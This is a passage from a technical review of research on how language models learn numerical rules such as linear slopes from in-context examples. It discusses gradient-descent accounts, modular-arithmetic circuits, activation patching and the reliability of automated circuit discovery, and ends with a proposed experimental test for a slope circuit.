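Akata and colleagues tried to infer what kinds of function language models are biased towards. They calculated how probable the language models' predictions were under statistical models that assume jagged or smooth functions, and the jagged assumption fitted best. It also fitted best for predictors designed for smooth functions, because a statistical model that assumes jagged functions spreads its probability more widely. After a correction for this, smoother functions sometimes fitted better. Fine-tuning on smooth functions shifted the language models' predictions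 strongly towards the smooth assumption. A circuit found in one version of a model might therefore not describe a fine-tuned version.

### Recalling a rule and learning one

A model can answer correctly because it learned the rule from the examples or because it recalled something similar from its training. To separate the two, *Learning vs Retrieval* (Nafar, Venable and Kordjamshidi, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B with up to 100 examples from real data on insurance costs, used-car prices and university admissions.

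| Prompt | What the model can use | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Real names, no examples | Knowledge from training | Often poor, especially for admissions |
| Labels such as "Feature 1", true outputs | The examples | Better than having no examples |
| Real names, true outputs | Both | Generally best |
| Real names, random outputs | Knowledge that conflicts with the examples | Worst |

Random outputs worsened predictions more as the number of examples grew, which would not happen if the models ignored the outputs. The models therefore learn from the numbers in the prompt and also use prior knowledge about cars or insurance.

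Nafar and colleagues argue that Vacareanu and colleagues did not adequately rule out that the test functions had appeared in the models' training data. The objection is weaker for the linear tests, because Vacareanu and colleagues drew the coefficients at random. A model may have learned in training that straight lines are common, but it still has to infer the slope of a particular line from the examples.

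Examples can also make a model use its knowledge less. Jang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Examples Suppress Scientific Knowledge Recall in LLMs*, gave 60 science problems, each solvable with a textbook formula, to GPT-5.2. They then added ten examples generated by the same formula. The share of solutions that relied only on the formula fell by 6 to 20 percentage points in every subject. Accuracy fell from 88.3% to 72.7% in economics. It rose from 55.3% to 68.7% in geoscience, where the model had often applied the right formula with the wrong conventions.

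In one economics problem, GPT-5.2 correctly calculated a quantity of 66.7 but then stopped using the formula. It took two examples, with quantities of 60 and 70, and interpolated linearly between their answers, which gave 1,544.8 instead of 1,481.5. The same model can switch between a known formula and local interpolation, so there may be no single regression circuit to find. These solutions also included written reasoning, which lets a model spread a calculation over many tokens, while most circuit studies examine a single pass through the network. Reading the written steps is not a reliable substitute for circuit analysis, since Vacareanu and colleagues found that models' explanations sometimes disagreed with their predictions.

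### Whether language models run gradient descent

The gradient-descent account comes from networks trained only on regression. In 2023, Dai and colleagues extended it to language models, arguing that learning from examples resembles fine-tuning the model on them. This claim is much stronger than that of von Oswald and colleagues, because fine-tuning updates the language model's weights, whereas von Oswald's networks took gradient steps on the few coefficients of a linear rule.

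Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, distinguish two claims. The first is that some set of transformer weights can carry out gradient descent on a given task. The second is that ordinary training on text produces such weights and that the model uses them for any task. Evidence for the first claim gives little support to the second.

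Their main argument against the second claim is that gradient descent averages over all the examples, so order makes no difference, whereas the answers of LLaMA-7B varied with the order of eight examples. This rules out exact gradient descent, but an approximation could still depend on order, because early examples in a language model cannot attend to later ones. If each layer corrected the errors left by the previous layer, it would correct the early examples using less information.

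Shen and colleagues also point out that von Oswald and colleagues' construction requires more than 99.99% of the query and key weights to be zero, whereas LLaMA has far fewer near-zero weights. This argument is weaker because the number of zeros depends on the choice of coordinates. Rotating the residual stream and the weights together would remove most of the zeros without changing the computation.

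Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, re-examined the evidence of Dai and colleagues, who had compared how prompt examples and fine-tuning change a model's attention outputs. Deutch and colleagues showed that the original measure could give two unrelated random changes a score of 0.25. On a corrected measure, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation, the pretrained model averaged 0.086 over five datasets, while a model with random weights, which cannot learn from examples, averaged 0.088. On a second measure, based on attention scores, the pretrained model scored 0.22 and the random model 0.15.

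They also identified a problem with the theory. In fine-tuning, the update to each layer depends on the layers after it, but when a model reads a prompt, information flows only from earlier layers to later ones. They designed a version of gradient descent that updates each layer without using later ones. This version raised the first score, averaged over six datasets, from 0.102 to 0.167, which is still low.

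These results are strong evidence against the idea that language models in effect fine-tune themselves. They provide little evidence about numerical rules, because the experiments used tasks such as classifying reviews and news stories. A language model given pairs of numbers could still take something like a gradient step on two coefficients.

### A small network that infers two coefficients

The most detailed account of a transformer inferring slopes comes from He, Doshi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to grok*. They trained small transformers on rules of the form

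z = ax + by modulo 29,

where only the remainder after division by 29 counts. A prompt gives up to 32 examples of x, y and z, but never gives a or b. There are 29 × 29 = 841 possible rules. The team trained on some of them and tested on others. Six-layer networks could learn new rules once training included at least 256.

The predictions matched two methods. One is ratio matching, in which the network finds an example whose inputs have the same ratio as the query's, then scales its output. Suppose the rule is z = 6x + 6y modulo 29 and the prompt gives (1, 2) → 18. The query (3, 6) is three times the example, so the answer is 3 × 18 = 54, which reduces to 25. This is still a kind of matching, but the answer need not appear in the prompt. A single example covers only 28 of the 840 nonzero queries.

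The other method, modular regression, combines examples. If the prompt also gives (1, 3) → 24, the network can answer the query (2, 5) by adding the two examples, which gives 18 + 24 = 42, or 13 modulo 29. Two examples with different ratios are enough to answer every query. Four-layer networks switched from ratio matching to modular regression as the prompt gained examples, while two-layer networks mostly kept matching ratios.

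He and colleagues also looked for the parts of the network that do this. In the two-layer network, one first-layer head attends to the current token and the two before it, which lets it read the numbers within one example. Plotted in two dimensions, its outputs form a circle of smaller circles, with the numbers arranged by their logarithms. Every nonzero number is a power of 27 modulo 29, and its logarithm is the exponent of that power. Multiplying numbers adds their logarithms, so the network can multiply by rotating around a circle. A second-layer head attends to earlier examples, and the arrangement of its outputs changes with the rule.

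Layers after these heads respond similarly to inputs with the same ratio y/x, as ratio matching requires. With more examples, the last layer of the four-layer network instead responds similarly to inputs with the same value of ax + by, as modular regression requires.

This goes well beyond a constant shift, because the network has to work out two multipliers. But the evidence for what each component does comes mainly from how its activations are arranged, which is weaker than showing that changing them alters the answers. He et al. acknowledge that they do not understand every component of the deeper networks. Modular arithmetic also leaves out much of ordinary regression. Its numbers wrap around, so 28 is next to 0 and no number is larger than another. It therefore has no equivalent of extrapolating beyond the examples or being nearly right.

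### Looking for a slope in larger models

An informal experiment with Llama 3 8B used the rule y = 2x + 3, with examples such as 28 → 59 and 86 → 175. It patched the residual stream from a prompt with examples into one without them, to find the earliest layer at which the second run followed something like the rule.

At first, patching worked from layer 12. Ablating every attention head in layers 10 and 11 hardly changed the answer to the original prompt, but heads in layer 13 became much more active, and patching worked only from layer 14. After layer 13 was ablated, heads in layer 15 became more active, and patching worked only from layer 16. When layer 15 was ablated too, the model still answered correctly, but patching transferred the first prompt's answer instead of its rule.

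These results suggest that many heads can supply the rule. Some of them may be the add-k heads, which are in layers 13 and 15 of the instruction-trained version of the model. But the experiment did not measure success rates over many prompts or separate the slope from the constant.

Models built for numerical prediction may be no easier to study. TabPFN is a transformer trained to predict one column of a table from the others, using the rows in its context as examples. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) gave it data following z = αx + βy and trained probes to read α and β from its activations. The probes had some success within a single dataset, but performed poorly when trained on activations from many datasets combined. TabPFN therefore seems to encode the coefficients differently for each dataset. That would be a serious obstacle to patching, because activations that encode a slope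 in one prompt might not encode it in another. For time-series models such as Chronos, the causal evidence concerns copying earlier parts of the series, not estimating coefficients.

### The prospects for a slope circuit

The add-k results are the best reason for optimism that circuit analysis can reach regression, because an automated search narrowed the source of k to a few heads. If language models compute "times two" the way they compute "plus three", the same search might find heads that encode a slope.

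A slope is harder to isolate, partly because it lacks a natural comparison. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* could compare off-by-one sums with ordinary ones, but y = 2x + 3 has no such default. Comparing it with y = 3x + 3 changes the example outputs, so a patch might carry their size as well as the slope. Careful choice of numbers reduces the problem. Consider these two prompts:

> 1 → 5, 2 → 7, 3 → 9
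> 1 → 4, 2 → 7, 3 → 10

The two sets of examples have the same inputs and the same average output, but the first follows y = 2x + 3 and the second follows y = 3x + 1. Any difference between them must come from how the outputs vary with the inputs.

Researchers understand less about the calculation after the heads. The model has to multiply the slope by the new input, probably using MLP layers, and researchers haven't yet explained even how those layers add k.

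Answers that span several tokens add another difficulty. Suppose a model writes one digit at a time and the rule changes from y = 2x + 3 to y = 3x + 3. At x = 10 the answer goes from 23 to 33, and only the first digit changes. At x = 6 it goes from 15 to 21, and both digits change. Measuring only the first digit can therefore miss part of the effect, while measuring later digits requires accounting for the digits already written. Models with a token for each whole number avoid this problem for small whole-number answers, but not for decimals.

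Predictions alone may not show which algorithm a model uses. If three examples lie exactly on a line, the model could reach the same answer by least squares, by finding the line through any two of the points, or by recalling a familiar formula. It may also use several of these methods at once.

### How far to trust a discovered circuit

Automated search could make the task manageable, but recent studies show its results need careful interpretation. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits for six tasks, including addition, from five models. They first looked at whole attention heads and MLP layers. The circuits were consistent within a task. With one extraction method, the typical example shared 88.6% of its circuit with the circuit for the whole task. But removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing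 another task's circuit. The circuits consisted largely of MLP layers that many tasks need.

Circuits made of individual neurons had the opposite problem. Removing a task's circuit hurt performance on that task much more than on others, but a typical example shared only about 4% of its neurons with that circuit.

The circuit also depended on the extraction method, and in Li and Subramani's comparison the method affected it more than the task did. They measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of components in both by the number in at least one. Two methods applied to the same task gave an overlap of 0.23, while one of those methods applied to two different tasks gave 0.56.

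Circuits that look different may still do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a copying task like the one induction heads perform. They varied how common the tokens were and repeated each extraction. The circuits' connections differed, even between repeated runs, but circuits found with rare tokens generally worked for common ones and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeating a search and keeping the connections that recur is therefore a sensible precaution.

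They also found that a common shortcut can inflate the apparent accuracy of circuits by up to 85 percentage points. The shortcut is to keep every outgoing connection of the selected components, instead of only the connections the search selected.

The opposite error is to treat several mechanisms as one. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, searched for a circuit using an equal mixture of arithmetic problems and questions about which object was in which box. Circuits found for each task separately failed on the other, but the circuit found on the mixture reproduced 92% of the full model's preference for the right answer in arithmetic and 70% in the box task. A researcher who saw only those two scores could not tell that the circuit combined two mechanisms.

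The same can happen within a single task. Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of task variants that differed in wording, complexity or subject. Each variant's circuit worked for the other in only 43 pairs. These included all nine pairs involving repeated sequences and three of the five for addition, so these circuits may be more stable than most. They recommend grouping examples by the components they depend on before searching for circuits. For regression, this could separate queries that a model answers by averaging nearby outputs from those that require fitting a line.

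Reports of shared circuits also depend on how researchers compare the circuits. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, studied transformers trained to predict steps in formal proofs. Two versions of a model appeared to share many important heads, but much of this overlap disappeared when they broke ties between equally scored heads at random. The overlap between groups of connections was low, sometimes close to chance. A claim that regression and copying share a circuit would need the same checks.

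### A test for a slope circuit

To show that a language model estimates a slope, researchers would need to find a variable that represents it, change that variable, and check that predictions for every input change as the rule requires.

A patching experiment needs to test more than one input. Suppose a researcher takes activations from a prompt that follows y = 3x + 3, with a final query of x = 6, and patches them into prompts that follow y = 2x + 3. If the patch carries the rule, the answer at x = 6 should change from 15 to 21. But the same change would occur if the patch carried a constant shift of 6, or just the answer 21. The table shows how other inputs distinguish these cases.

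| Query x | Before patching | Patch carries the slope | Patch carries a shift of 6 | Patch carries the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 6 | 11 | 21 |
| 6 | 15 | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| 10 | 23 | 33 | 29 | 21 |
| 20 | 43 | 63 | 49 | 21 |

If the patch carries the slope, its effect must grow by 1 each time x grows by 1, even if the model stores the line in another form, such as a slope and an average output. The queries should include values well outside the range of the examples, to rule out averaging. Setting the variable to an intermediate slope, such as 2.5, would test whether the model uses it as a quantity or only to select among a few familiar rules.

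Passing this test would show that the model uses a slope, but not how it calculates one. To find out how, researchers could change one example at a time and measure the effect on the variable. With the examples 1 → 5, 2 → 7 and 4 → 11, least squares makes the following predictions.

| Change to the examples | Change in the least-squares slope |
|---|---|
| 5 becomes 6 | −0.29 |
| 7 becomes 8 | −0.07 |
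| 11 becomes 12 | +0.36 |

A model that drew a line through only the last two examples would not respond to the first change, and would respond to the others by −0.5 and +0.5. A model that recalled a familiar rule might not respond until the examples fitted a different rule better. To trace the circuit, researchers would then have to identify the heads and MLP layers that produce these responses, and show that interrupting the connections between them stops the variable from following the examples.
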